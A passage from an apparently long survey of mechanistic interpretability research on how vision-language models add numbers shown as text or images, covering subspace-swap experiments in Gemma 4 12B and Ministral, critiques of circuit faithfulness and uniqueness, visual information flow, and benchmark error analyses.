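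The model wrote 57 in 69.2% of such cases and 52 in 3.7%. When both sets of coordinates came from the 52 problem, it wrote 52 in 79.9% of cases. The probability of the first digit was nearly the same in both versions, at 0.965 and 0.963.

In a follow-up, they supplied the "5" themselves and looked only at the next prediction. The second digit from the latent coordinates, here "7", was the top choice in 77.6% of cases. Its average probability was 0.737, compared with 0.020 when the latent coordinates came from an unrelated number that also begins with 5.

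Juan and colleagues edited the vector at the end of the prompt, but the model processes the "5" at a new position, so the information about the "7" must have reached that position through attention, which reads what the model stored at earlier positions. They compared the edit's effect at the new position with the natural difference between answers of 57 and 52, looking only at the digit directions. The cosine similarity rose from 0.11 after layer 44 to 0.72 after layer 45, so much of the conversion happens in layer 45.

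Gemma 4 12B has therefore usually computed the second digit before it prints the first, for both typed and drawn problems. This couldn't be seen in the first-digit circuits of Nikankin and colleagues. Baeumel and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B had no units group when it began a three-digit answer, but both findings can hold, because they were looking for groups of MLP neurons and the units digit of a three-digit answer is two steps away.

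The test with 52 and 57 shows only that the latent directions control the next digit, although Juan and colleagues conclude that they store the complete result for later digits. When the two answers differed in both digits, as 52 and 67 do, the model wrote a combination such as 57 in 51.6% of cases. The latent tens digit had little effect on what the model wrote. Three-digit answers would be a stronger test, because a stored complete result should determine both remaining digits.

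### A smaller role for waves

Text-only models represent numbers partly through waves, and Gemma 4 12B has similar patterns. From about layer 35, its vectors for typed results begin to form a circle arranged by last digit. To test how much these patterns matter, Juan and colleagues swapped only the 11 learned directions that align most closely with the waves. This recovered 23% of the full effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

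The comparison favours Llama somewhat, because its subspace had only 16 directions and Gemma's had 22. The other 11 directions in Gemma recovered 7% by themselves, so the effect isn't concentrated in them either. The full effect appears only when all 22 change together.

Juan and colleagues conclude that Gemma's representation of number is more distributed. Tokenisation could also explain part of the gap, because Llama prints the whole answer as one token. In Gemma, an edit that changed only the first digit would count as a failure.

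### The replication in Ministral

Juan and colleagues repeated much of the analysis in Ministral 3 14B, using 32 directions after layer 37 of 40. Swaps were much less effective in this model, producing the donor's complete answer in only 30% to 40% of cases. Even copying the whole vector at the final position had only about half the full effect on additions.

Within those limits, the latent directions still controlled the next digit. When the latent coordinates came from one answer and the other coordinates from a different one, the second digit of the answer that supplied the latent coordinates was the top choice in 38.9% of cases. The rate was the same when both sets of coordinates came from the same answer.

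The arrangement of numbers was also similar across the four conditions. Ministral's latent directions identified the right one of 20 unseen results in 93.4% of cases, but random directions with no overlap with the digit scores did so in 72.3%, so information about the number is evidently spread widely through the residual stream. The replication doesn't include the experiment in which a rotated change from text alters the answer to a drawn problem, so the rise from 53.2% to 91.4% was measured only in Gemma.

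### A finished result is not an addition

By layer 43 the model may have finished adding, since the result becomes readable about eight layers earlier. As a check, Juan and colleagues used a task that needs no addition. They asked the model to "Repeat this number: 43" and projected its vector onto the latent directions learned from arithmetic. After a fitted rotation, the right number was the nearest in 65.1% of cases, compared with 57.9% between two arithmetic conditions with equally little data per number.

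Juan and colleagues accept this point. They think the latent directions represent a numerical result that the model can reach in several ways, and they don't claim to have found the part of the model that does the addition. Their view even fits the low component overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models. If different neurons add typed and drawn numbers, the results would probably lie along somewhat different directions.

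The reason the two arrangements match so closely is less clear. The model might have learned one concept of number from text and images together, or the match might arise because the last few layers have to turn both representations into the same digits. The split into readout and latent directions shows that the digit being printed can't be the only explanation, but the match could still come from preparing the next digit, which is also part of the output. Repeating the rotation test well before layer 35, on the numbers being added, could get closer to the addition itself. If a rotated change from a typed 35 to a typed 45 also changed how the model adds a drawn 35, text and images would share more than the form of the answer.

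### Whether the method creates the effect

DAS searches for directions that change the answer, so it might find some that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen. For example, a vector might have one entry that differs between two prompts but doesn't affect the output, and another that would affect the output but is the same for both prompts.

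Suppose the vectors are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and only the second entry affects the output. Copying the second vector over the first leaves that entry at 0, so the output doesn't change. Swapping only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (2, 2), which raises the entry to 2 and changes the output. This swap activates a pathway that neither prompt uses, but it makes the diagonal seem to carry information. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

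Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by keeping only the part that the next layer can read, and call the direction illusory if most of its effect disappears. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a toy network that copies its input through one hidden unit. Swapping that unit's value changes the output from 1 to 5, as intended. Keeping only the readable part of the direction changes the output from 1 to just 1.8, so the direction would count as illusory even though it plainly carries the signal. They also point out that the supposedly illusory directions in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases.

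The illusion is less likely in Gemma because the swaps succeeded far more often, in 69% to 86% of cases, and because they were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely than inside an MLP.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) raises a broader concern about how DAS learns its directions. The paper proves that the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole vector. In the example above, the swap along the diagonal raises the second entry by 2 and a swap along the other diagonal would lower it by 2, which gives the whole vector's effect of zero. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole whenever the rest has the opposite effect, and training that keeps rewarding a larger effect tends to select such parts. In a small text model, swapping along one learned direction moved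 the output three times as far as copying the whole vector did.

Juan and colleagues trained R with an objective of this kind, and they report no result for copying the whole vector in Gemma, though it would be easy to obtain. If a whole-vector copy at layer 43 produced the donor's answer in 90% of cases, the learned directions could plausibly be a large part of what the model normally uses, but if it did so in only 50%, some of their effect would come from the training. This objection applies less to the arrangement of numbers, because they measured it on unedited vectors, although DAS chose the directions they examined.

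Another worry is that a flexible enough method could find any structure researchers looked for. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them is unrestricted. With flexible nonlinear maps, they got a perfect score even on language models with random weights. DAS avoids the general problem because it allows only linear maps. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that these maps can "learn the task" too.

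One safeguard is to test a map on cases unlike those in training. In a task where the model completes a sentence with a person's name, Sutter and colleagues' maps failed when the test used new names. Juan and colleagues' rotations passed a comparable test, since they worked on results left out of the fit. But the 22 directions came from training on problems with results across the full range. One could instead train R without any results in the forties, for example, and then test swaps to 43. This would show whether the directions represent number in general or only the numbers they were trained to control.

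### The missing attention heads

Juan and colleagues haven't identified the attention heads that carry the second digit from the end of the prompt to the next position, and they list this as an open question. The circuit connecting the representation to its effect is therefore still unknown, as is whether typed and drawn problems use the same heads for this step.

The search should be fairly small, because the edit comes after layer 43 and only the few remaining layers can carry its effect forward. Researchers could supply the "5", restore the output of one head at a time to its unedited value, and see which restorations make the "7" disappear. Doing this separately for typed and drawn problems would show whether the same heads read both rotated versions of the number.

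## The sceptical view: no complete arithmetic circuit has been isolated

A sceptic can accept that swapping 22 coordinates changes the answer from 52 to 71, and that 3% of a model's components preserve most of its preference for the right first digit, but still doubt that anyone has isolated a complete arithmetic circuit. Such a circuit would take in the picture of "17 + 35", pick out the two numbers, add them and write both digits of 52, and researchers would be able to say what each part does. None of the three views includes a circuit that meets this description.

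### What a complete circuit has to satisfy

The parts must be sufficient, meaning the model still answers 52 when researchers overwrite everything else, and necessary, meaning that overwriting only those parts ruins the answer. They must also include everything important. Finally, someone must understand each part's function well enough to predict what it will do with other numbers.

A circuit can meet some of these requirements but not others. Suppose two separate groups of neurons can each add 17 and 35. Either group is sufficient when the other is overwritten, but neither is necessary, and researchers who find only one have missed half of how the model does the addition.

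Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list four ways to test a circuit by patching. Applied to pictures of sums, they look like this:

| Picture the model receives | What researchers do | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| 17 + 35 | Overwrite everything outside the circuit with activations from 17 + 45 | "5" still wins |
| 17 + 35 | Overwrite only the circuit | "5" loses |
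| 17 + 45 | Copy the circuit's activations from 17 + 35 | "5" wins |
| 17 + 45 | Copy everything except the circuit from 17 + 35 | "6" still wins |

Nikankin and colleagues measure faithfulness with the test in the top row. Juan and colleagues' swaps resemble the one in the third row, which is less strict because the copied values can spread through any later component, whether or not it belongs to the circuit. The tests in the other two rows show whether the circuit is necessary.

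The next table scores the three main studies on their results for sums in pictures.

| Requirement | Nikankin and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Juan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts suffice | Mostly, for the first digit (faithfulness of 80% to 84%) | Not tested on the sum | To change the answer, in 69% to 75% of swaps; not to compute it |
| The parts are necessary | Estimated for one component at a time | Not tested on the sum | Swaps need the digit directions; whether the model needs the subspace is unknown |
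| Nothing important is missing | No: later digits and the image encoder are outside the circuit | No: error nodes and the image encoder remain unexplained | No: the reading and adding happen before the edit |
| Each part's job is known | Only for whole groups of positions | Experts named the features, but their role in the sum is uncertain | For two groups of directions, not for any head or neuron |

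Combining the best entry in each row would not produce a circuit for any one model, because each of the three studies used a different model. The components come from Gemma-3-12B, the features from Gemma-3-4B and the directions from Gemma 4 12B.

Some of the gaps would be easy to close. In Gemma 4 12B, researchers could replace each of the 22 coordinates with its average over all problems and check whether the model still answers 52. If it did, the subspace would be useful for controlling the answer, but the model would not depend on it. The gaps in the middle column are harder to close because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, their method takes so much human effort that quantitative evaluation is difficult.

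### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

The strongest entries in the table are the faithfulness scores, but Miller and colleagues found that such scores can vary greatly with the details of the test. They re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2, a text-only model. The circuit is for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name, "Mary". Its discoverers had replaced the activations of the attention heads outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences, and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

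Miller and colleagues varied these choices. The scores rose substantially when they overwrote individual connections between components instead of whole components. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. The scores fell when they used activations from one other sentence instead of an average, and when they overwrote activations without regard to token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name.

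Even the order of averaging made a difference. With invented figures, suppose the full model's logit difference is 10 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 6 and 1.5. One can average first and then divide, or divide first and then average:

$$\frac{(6 + 1.5)/2}{(10 + 1)/2} = 68\%, \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{10} + \frac{1.5}{1}\right) = 105\%$$

In GPT-2, dividing first gave substantially higher scores. Nikankin and colleagues also divide first. Their scores aren't necessarily inflated, since they use a different baseline and task, but it would be worth computing the scores both ways.

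An average can also hide large differences between prompts. In GPT-2, the middle half of the faithfulness scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The drawn arithmetic circuit in Qwen2-7B-VL has an average faithfulness of 81.9%. It could score about 82% on nearly every problem, or poorly on many problems and far above 100% on others. Only the first case would suggest that the circuit does the same thing each time.

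Miller and colleagues show why even a better test may be unable to identify a circuit's components unless researchers first decide what the task is. They used tiny transformers compiled from written instructions, so the correct algorithm is known. One of them reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's, and it has a connection that carries only the position of each character. Whether that connection seems to matter depends on how researchers ablate it. If they overwrite it with its value from another input, nothing changes, because the positions are the same. If they set it to zero, the model loses the positions and fails. Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes on these models until Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that fitted the kind of ablation the methods used. All three then recovered it perfectly.

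The same thing probably happens with sums. If every picture shows black characters in the same place on a white square, a component that locates the expression will have much the same activation for "17 + 35" and "17 + 45". Patching from one to the other will barely change that activation, so the component won't appear in the circuit, even though the model couldn't read the numbers without it. Setting components to zero might reveal it.

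Nikankin and colleagues follow the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) in overwriting components with activations from another prompt and in how they normalise the result. A common procedure makes circuits easier to compare, and their main comparison, between typed and drawn problems, requires only that the procedure not be biased towards either. The procedure is less helpful for deciding whether 3% of the components are *the* circuit for drawn arithmetic, since another reasonable ablation could select a different 3%.

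### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit could pass every faithfulness test and still be one of many that do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to try every possibility. One of them computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. (XOR is also the last digit of the sum of two binary digits, so this is about the simplest piece of addition there is.) There are different ways to compute it:

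$$A \oplus B = (A \lor B) \land \lnot (A \land B) = (A \land \lnot B) \lor (\lnot A \land B)$$

The middle formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The one on the right checks separately for each of the two cases where one input is 1 and the other is 0. They always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so a network that follows one isn't following the other.

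The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran its possible sub-networks in isolation and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per sub-network, about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They counted a match as perfect if swapping those neurons' values always had the effect expected under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

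Both directions are relevant to the arithmetic studies, since Nikankin and colleagues start from components and Juan and colleagues start from a quantity. The toy networks also had to meet stricter criteria. More alternatives are possible for a circuit with 80% faithfulness than for one that must never make a mistake.

Vision-language models provide some direct evidence of this, since their typed and drawn circuits are interchangeable at the final position even though their components there differ somewhat.

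It's harder to say how common this is in large models. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. But training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, with no significant further change beyond four gates. A language model has far more neurons than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so the first trend suggests more explanations and the second suggests fewer. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They accept that the problem might not extend to language models, but think that anyone who believes it doesn't should show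 why.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Three of the same four researchers, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), then examined how much a circuit depends on the data used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats a component's importance as an average estimated from a limited number of prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For each task they drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts, reran the whole search on each, and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits. They also paraphrased the prompts, changed the strength of the corruption, and varied settings such as whether to combine scores by mean or median.

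The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. Approximation caused only part of the variation. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every connection on every prompt in one of the tasks, and found that the same connection's effect varied widely from prompt to prompt. Gradient-based estimates, including the integrated-gradients kind that Nikankin and colleagues use, added noise.

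Averaging over many prompts helps, but not completely. Suppose a neuron's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation twice its mean. With 750 prompts, roughly the number Nikankin and colleagues used for each arithmetic circuit, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{750}} \approx 0.07$$

times the mean, so the estimate will usually be within about 15% of the true value. That's accurate enough for a neuron far above the cut-off. But any neuron whose true score is within 15% of the cut-off could end up on either side of it, and there may be thousands of them. The most important components are therefore likely to be stable while the rest of the circuit changes from sample to sample.

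This is another reason to be cautious about the 38% overlap between typed and drawn circuits at the final position. The tests that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024 wouldn't show how much of the difference comes from sampling. Méloux and colleagues point out that these tests check whether a fixed circuit is faithful, not whether another sample would have produced a different one.

Better methods may reduce this instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares the integrated-gradients method for connections with a newer one called CEAP, on GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. When the data were resampled, circuits from CEAP overlapped with one another at least as much as those from the older method, and were about as faithful. Some of the instability therefore comes from the estimates rather than the model.

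The same paper reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching for each circuit separately. Different arithmetic operations may also activate distinct circuits, but Nikankin and colleagues combined them. Searching separately for sums and products shown in images might produce smaller and more stable circuits.

### Information that is present and information that is used

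Decoding a number from part of a model is not enough to show what that part does. Huang and Chang (2025) show this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a 12-layer vision transformer, which they trained to count black squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes on pictures with 1 to 10 objects. The model has a vector for each patch of the picture and one for a classification token, whose final vector determines the answer.

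At each layer, Huang and Chang tested whether a simple linear classifier could predict the total count from a vector, and whether the network's answer changed when they replaced that vector with one from a picture with a different count.

For the second question, they used pairs of pictures, such as one with two objects and a copy with one of them removed. They took the vector for the object that was in both pictures from the two-object run and put it into the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2. The object was the same in both pictures, so the vector must have contained something about the rest of the picture, but the classifiers could predict the total only poorly from such vectors. In the final layers, the classifiers were right over 90% of the time, but replacing the vectors no longer changed the answer.

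Similarly, a classifier could read the count from the classification token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token there didn't change the answer. Replacing it changed the answer only in the final layers, presumably because attention was still adding information to the token before then.

The evidence comes from one network and 20 pairs of pictures, in which the objects exactly fill the patches. Part of the final-layer result follows from the design, since the answer comes from the classification token, which the object vectors can't affect after the last attention block. The middle-layer result is more informative, though "used without being decodable" slightly overstates it. Moving one object's vector from a picture with three objects into a picture with only that object raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The vectors seem to carry a rough signal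 about the count, which is too imprecise for a classifier to decode but enough to raise the network's answer by one.

The same caution applies to sums, because nobody has shown that the model uses the visual "3" that Yang and colleagues found for 1 + 2. The growing similarity between the vectors for visual and text tokens doesn't show how the model uses them. Juan and colleagues have better evidence because their swaps change the answer, but learned directions can exaggerate how much the model normally relies on them.

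The opposite mismatch could be a bigger obstacle to completing the circuit. If the model adds 17 and 35 using vectors from which no classifier can clearly read either number, researchers who look for readable digits and sums will miss the step where the addition happens.

### Difficulties that only images bring

Most of these objections apply equally to typed sums and sums shown in images. The evidence on ablation, uniqueness and sampling comes largely from small text-only models. Images add a few further difficulties.

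One obstacle is the number of visual tokens. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 neurons at each position. An image takes up 256 positions, so there are about 89 million combinations of neuron and position to rank. The typed expression "17 + 35" takes up fewer than ten positions, so it has at most 3.5 million. Having more candidates probably puts more of them near the cut-off and so makes the circuit less stable. Across the five tasks and three models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the image circuits contained 15% of the components on average and the text circuits 7%.

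Neighbouring visual tokens can also contain the same information about a digit. If three tokens all encode that the second number begins with a 3, overwriting one of them may change nothing. A search that scores components one at a time would then underestimate the importance of all three. This is less of a problem for typed digits, at least in the early layers, where each digit has a single position.

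The positions in a picture also don't match those in a text one by one, so the failed exchange at the data positions could mean either that the components do different work in the two formats or that the right components were active in the wrong places. Comparing pictures with pictures would help to separate these explanations. In Gemma 3, researchers could move the whole expression by 56 pixels, the width of one visual token, and check whether the circuit moves with it. If even that produced a very different circuit, the lack of overlap between images and text would be weak evidence about how the model handles the two formats.

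Finally, a decoder circuit can in principle cover the whole path from typed digits to answer. When the digits are in an image, it can cover the whole path from pixels to answer only if the model has no image encoder, as in Gemma 4 12B.

### What a partial circuit is good for

One reply to the sceptic is that an explanation can be useful without being complete or unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, which holds that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what a model does. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

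By this standard, the work on drawn sums does fairly well. Juan and colleagues predicted that changing only the latent coordinates would turn an answer of 52 into 57. It did so in 69.2% of cases, compared with 8.9% when those coordinates came from an unrelated number. They also left out one pair of conditions, used the other pairs to predict how its latent directions should line up, and picked the right result from 20 unseen ones in 71.1% of cases, compared with 5% by chance.

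However, these predictions cover only the end of the computation. To predict which wrong answer the model will give if it misreads the 3 in 35, or whether it will make more mistakes when a sum needs a carry, a researcher would also need to know the earlier steps.

It's also fair to reply that hardly any circuit in a text-only model would meet all four requirements. The GPT-2 circuit for names is among the most studied, and its score depends on how one tests it. The researchers who proposed the Clock algorithm couldn't isolate the rotation, and those who found separate groups of neurons for each digit couldn't find the carry. If nearly every circuit fails the standard, we learn little about vision-language models in particular when theirs fail it too.

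But text-only arithmetic research has gone further in testing both what neurons do and whether the model needs them. Disabling the neurons in Llama3-8B that follow a particular rule harmed performance most on the problems that the rule covers. None of the three studies of drawn sums includes a similar test. A sceptic can reasonably ask for one without asking for a complete circuit.

A list of components may not be the best form of explanation in any case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that circuits are only one way to model a mechanism. In the 1990s, researchers described recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, by sorting their internal vectors into a few states and recording how the network moved between them. Such a description can be accurate even if nobody knows which neurons are responsible. Juan and colleagues' findings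 about the arrangement of numbers are closer to this kind of description than to a circuit diagram.

Redundancy, however, may be a property of the models rather than a failure of the methods. If a model has two sets of neurons that can each produce the 5 in 52, no single circuit will be both sufficient and necessary. Instead of looking for one, researchers could repeat the search on many resampled sets of problems and report how often each component appears. A neuron that appears in 98 of 100 circuits for drawn sums is probably part of how the model normally adds. If two groups of neurons tend to replace each other from one circuit to the next, researchers could disable each group separately and then both together. A large drop in accuracy only when both are disabled would be good evidence that the model has two ways of producing the same digit.

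## Whether images change how numbers are read or how they are added

To solve "17 + 35" from a picture, a model has to read the two numbers and then add them. It could use the same adding mechanism for images and text if images change only the reading, but it needs a separate circuit for sums in images if they also change the adding. The three views differ on which is the case, partly because they come from experiments on different stages of the computation.

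### What each view predicts

| View | Reading the numbers | Adding them | The result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different components, same work | Differs | Same work, partly different components | No claim |
| Partly visual calculation | Differs | Differs, because visual features take part | Visual and semantic features for one number |
| Shared geometry | No claim | No claim | Same arrangement, different directions |

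Suppose someone could insert the representation of a typed 35 into the later layers of a model that is working on a drawn sum. Nikankin and colleagues, who hold the view in the top row, should expect the model to use it without trouble, because they found that the components at the final position are interchangeable. Yang and colleagues should expect it to work less well, because if visual features have already begun to combine the drawn digits, a number inserted later can't change that part of the calculation. Juan and colleagues make no claim about addition, but a natural extension of their finding is that the numbers being added also lie along different directions, so the typed 35 would work only after a rotation.

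A model can add typed and drawn numbers with separate components and still represent the totals with a shared geometry. Suppose one group of neurons adds typed numbers and another group, sharing no neurons with the first, adds drawn ones. If each group writes its total along its own direction, the overlap is zero, but a single rotation and rescaling still turns any change in the typed result into the matching change in the drawn one. This is possible because overlap depends on which neurons take part, while the rotation test compares their outputs.

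The directions are still some evidence about the neurons, because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. If typed and drawn sums activated the same neurons equally, their results would lie along the same directions without any rotation. In Gemma 4 12B, directions learned from typed problems recovered only 33.4% of the effect on drawn ones, and those learned from drawn problems recovered 57.7% on typed ones. Both averages include pairs in which the operation also changes. The two kinds of sum therefore probably don't use the same neurons in the same way. The partial transfer could come from some shared neurons, or from separate neurons that add vectors in similar directions.

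### How information leaves the picture

Before a model can add two numbers at the final position, information about both has to get there from the visual tokens. The final position can attend to the visual tokens directly, or the information can pass through the question's tokens first. The second route would allow the model to convert drawn digits into a text-like form before adding them.

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (CVPR 2025), Zhang, Yadav and colleagues looked for the route information takes through the model by blocking attention. They prevented one set of tokens from attending to another over a few neighbouring layers and measured the relative change in the answer's probability, so that a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is a change of −75%. They tested four LLaVA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on roughly 5,500 questions about photographs, such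 as whether a door is made of wood or metal. They used only questions that the model answered correctly.

They found that information from the whole image enters the question's tokens in the lower layers, followed in the middle layers by information about the objects that matter for the answer. The combined information reaches the final position in the higher layers. If sums shown in images worked this way, information about the digits would pass through the question's tokens before the model added them.

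Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found both routes. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the key experiments on larger Qwen models and two other model families. They used pairs of pictures that give different answers to the same question, instead of blocking attention. In every layer, they replaced the vectors at the question's tokens with those from the run with the other picture, and left the visual tokens unchanged. The model then had two conflicting sources, so its answer showed which one it was using.

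| Task | Answers that followed the question's tokens: coloured shapes | The same: natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

The model evidently reads an object's identity directly from the visual tokens, but relies on the question's tokens to compare two positions. Which tokens it uses to determine a single object's position depends on the kind of image. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have to find the object first in a cluttered scene.

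Patching one layer at a time gave the same result. The effect was measured with a restoration score, the share of the possible change in probability that a patch achieves. If the other picture's answer has a probability of 0.02 without the patch, 0.47 with it and 0.92 when the model receives the other picture, the score is (0.47 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.5. For relative positions, patching the visual tokens affected the answer only in the earlier layers, before the information had moved to the question's tokens.

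When the question listed the possible answers, the naming task also depended on the question's tokens. Paraphrases that kept the task and answer format had no such effect. This may explain part of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues, since three of their six question types offer two options.

None of these tasks is arithmetic, and it isn't obvious which one a sum shown as an image resembles most. Recognising a "3" is like naming an object on a plain background, which uses the direct route, but combining two numbers in the right order is more like comparing two positions.

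In the circuits for drawn sums, Nikankin and colleagues found important components at the question's tokens. If two prompts have the same question and differ only in the picture, a component at one of these tokens can score highly only if its activation depends on the picture. So some information about the digits probably takes the indirect route, through those tokens. It could be the numbers themselves or something less specific, such as the approximate size of the result.

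### When the model takes another route

Salazar and colleagues then blocked the final position from attending to the visual tokens in every layer. The model normally uses this direct route on the naming task, but blocking it didn't change accuracy for coloured shapes and raised it by 1.4 percentage points for natural images. By itself, this result would suggest that the direct route is unimportant.

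In another experiment, Salazar and colleagues gave the model a picture of random noise and inserted the question's vectors from a run with the real picture. The model named every coloured shape correctly and was right on 81.9% of the natural images. The question's tokens therefore contain enough information to name the object, although the model does not normally use this information when the visual tokens also provide it.

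The indirect route may also have a substitute. Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the visual tokens reduced accuracy on relative positions by 34.9 points for natural images, but only by 10.5 points for coloured shapes. However, the block didn't cover special tokens, such as those that mark the prompt's structure, so some information may have passed through them.

Ablation results are hard to interpret because each outcome has more than one explanation. Suppose researchers disable the neurons that add typed numbers, and the model still solves sums shown in images as well as before. The model might have a separate adder for images, or it might normally use the disabled neurons for both inputs and have switched to others. If accuracy falls instead, the disabled neurons might add numbers from images, or they might only help to write the answer.

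The same caution applies to the finding that typed and drawn circuits are interchangeable at the question's tokens and the final position. A component from the typed circuit may be able to help with a drawn sum without normally doing so. The risk is smaller here than with random noise, because the components that Nikankin and colleagues overwrite push the model towards the wrong digit. In the naming task, a backup route had no effect when the usual route carried a conflicting answer. A swapped-in component that still helps produce the right digit is therefore more likely to be part of the normal computation, though the test can't prove it.

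### Errors in reading and errors in calculation

Models' mistakes provide evidence that doesn't depend on interventions. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve Visual Math Equations?* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four Qwen2.5-VL models on pairs of equations with two unknowns. The pictures showed the equations in different ways, but the kind of calculation stayed the same.

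| What the picture shows | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Printed equations, such as 7a + 3b = 33 | Over 97% |
| Small images of objects for the unknowns, printed numbers for the coefficients | 64% |
| Objects repeated as many times as the coefficient requires | Under 12% |

(The top figure is for prompts that asked for the solution in two steps.)

The difference between the lower two rows comes from counting. Across all models, counting accuracy was 74% for 2 to 5 objects, 40% for 6 to 10, and 9% for 16 to 20. A model has to count the objects in both equations correctly before doing any algebra. If it counted each correctly 40% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get both right only 16% of the time.

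Counting can't explain the fall in accuracy from over 97% to 64%, because the coefficients in the middle row are printed. Failure to recognise the objects can't explain it either, since the two models tested on recognition, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini, were right more than 90% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues attribute the rest to the difficulty of combining recognition with calculation. With three unknowns, the calculation itself becomes an obstacle, and accuracy on printed equations falls from 98% to 70%.

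The two-step prompt told the models to write out the printed equations before solving them, so they did the algebra on text they had produced themselves. Their high score therefore does not necessarily show that images leave the calculation intact. In the circuit studies, models have to get from the pixels of a drawn sum to the answer without writing it out first.

Asking a model to copy drawn arithmetic problems as well as solve them could separate reading errors from adding errors. Qwen2-7B-VL solved 67.6% of the drawn problems. If it copied the expressions from the same pictures correctly 98% of the time, most of its errors couldn't come from failing to recognise the digits. They would have to arise later, perhaps because the digits reach the adding mechanism too late or in an unsuitable form. If it copied only 70% correctly, poor reading would explain nearly all the errors.

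In *GSM8K-V*, Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with word problems. They turned 1,319 grade-school problems into sequences of pictures, with 5,343 pictures in all. One picture might show several crayons, another a price on a sign, and a third someone paying. The best of the 34 models they tested, Gemini-3-Pro, solved 59.1% of the picture versions and 95.7% of the original text problems. People solved 91.2% of the picture versions.

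Yuan and colleagues classified Gemini-3-Pro's mistakes, using another model for the initial labels. They attributed 42.8% to misreading something visible, such as a count or a price, and 53.2% to missing something that has to be inferred from the pictures, such as a purchase. Only 4.0% were errors in setting up an equation or calculating. Since the model failed on about 41% of the problems, these errors affected about 1.6% of all problems, which is less than its total error rate of 4.3% on text. These results show no sign that pictures made the calculation harder, although a problem the model had already misread would probably not count as a calculation error.

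When captions replaced the pictures in a control experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.1%, still far below its 94.9% on the original text. The remaining gap of 40 points involved no images, so vision isn't the only difficulty, and the captions must have left out or obscured relations that the original problems state. As with printed equations, the results place most errors before the calculation. But because the models reasoned step by step in words, the results can't show whether a model adds differently when it must do so internally.

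### The counting bottleneck

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the failure inside a model. They trained a small model, with two encoder and two decoder layers, to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures never showed more than 49 black stones.

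The model counted perfectly in both forms within these limits. With 50 or more stones, its accuracy fell to zero, although it could still count 99 characters in text. It often answered 49, the largest number it had learned to give for a picture, or a small number such as 5 or 6.

To test whether the encoder still distinguished the stones, Pang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its output. The classifier decides for each visual token whether there is a black stone at that position. Adding up its decisions gives what they call the hidden number:

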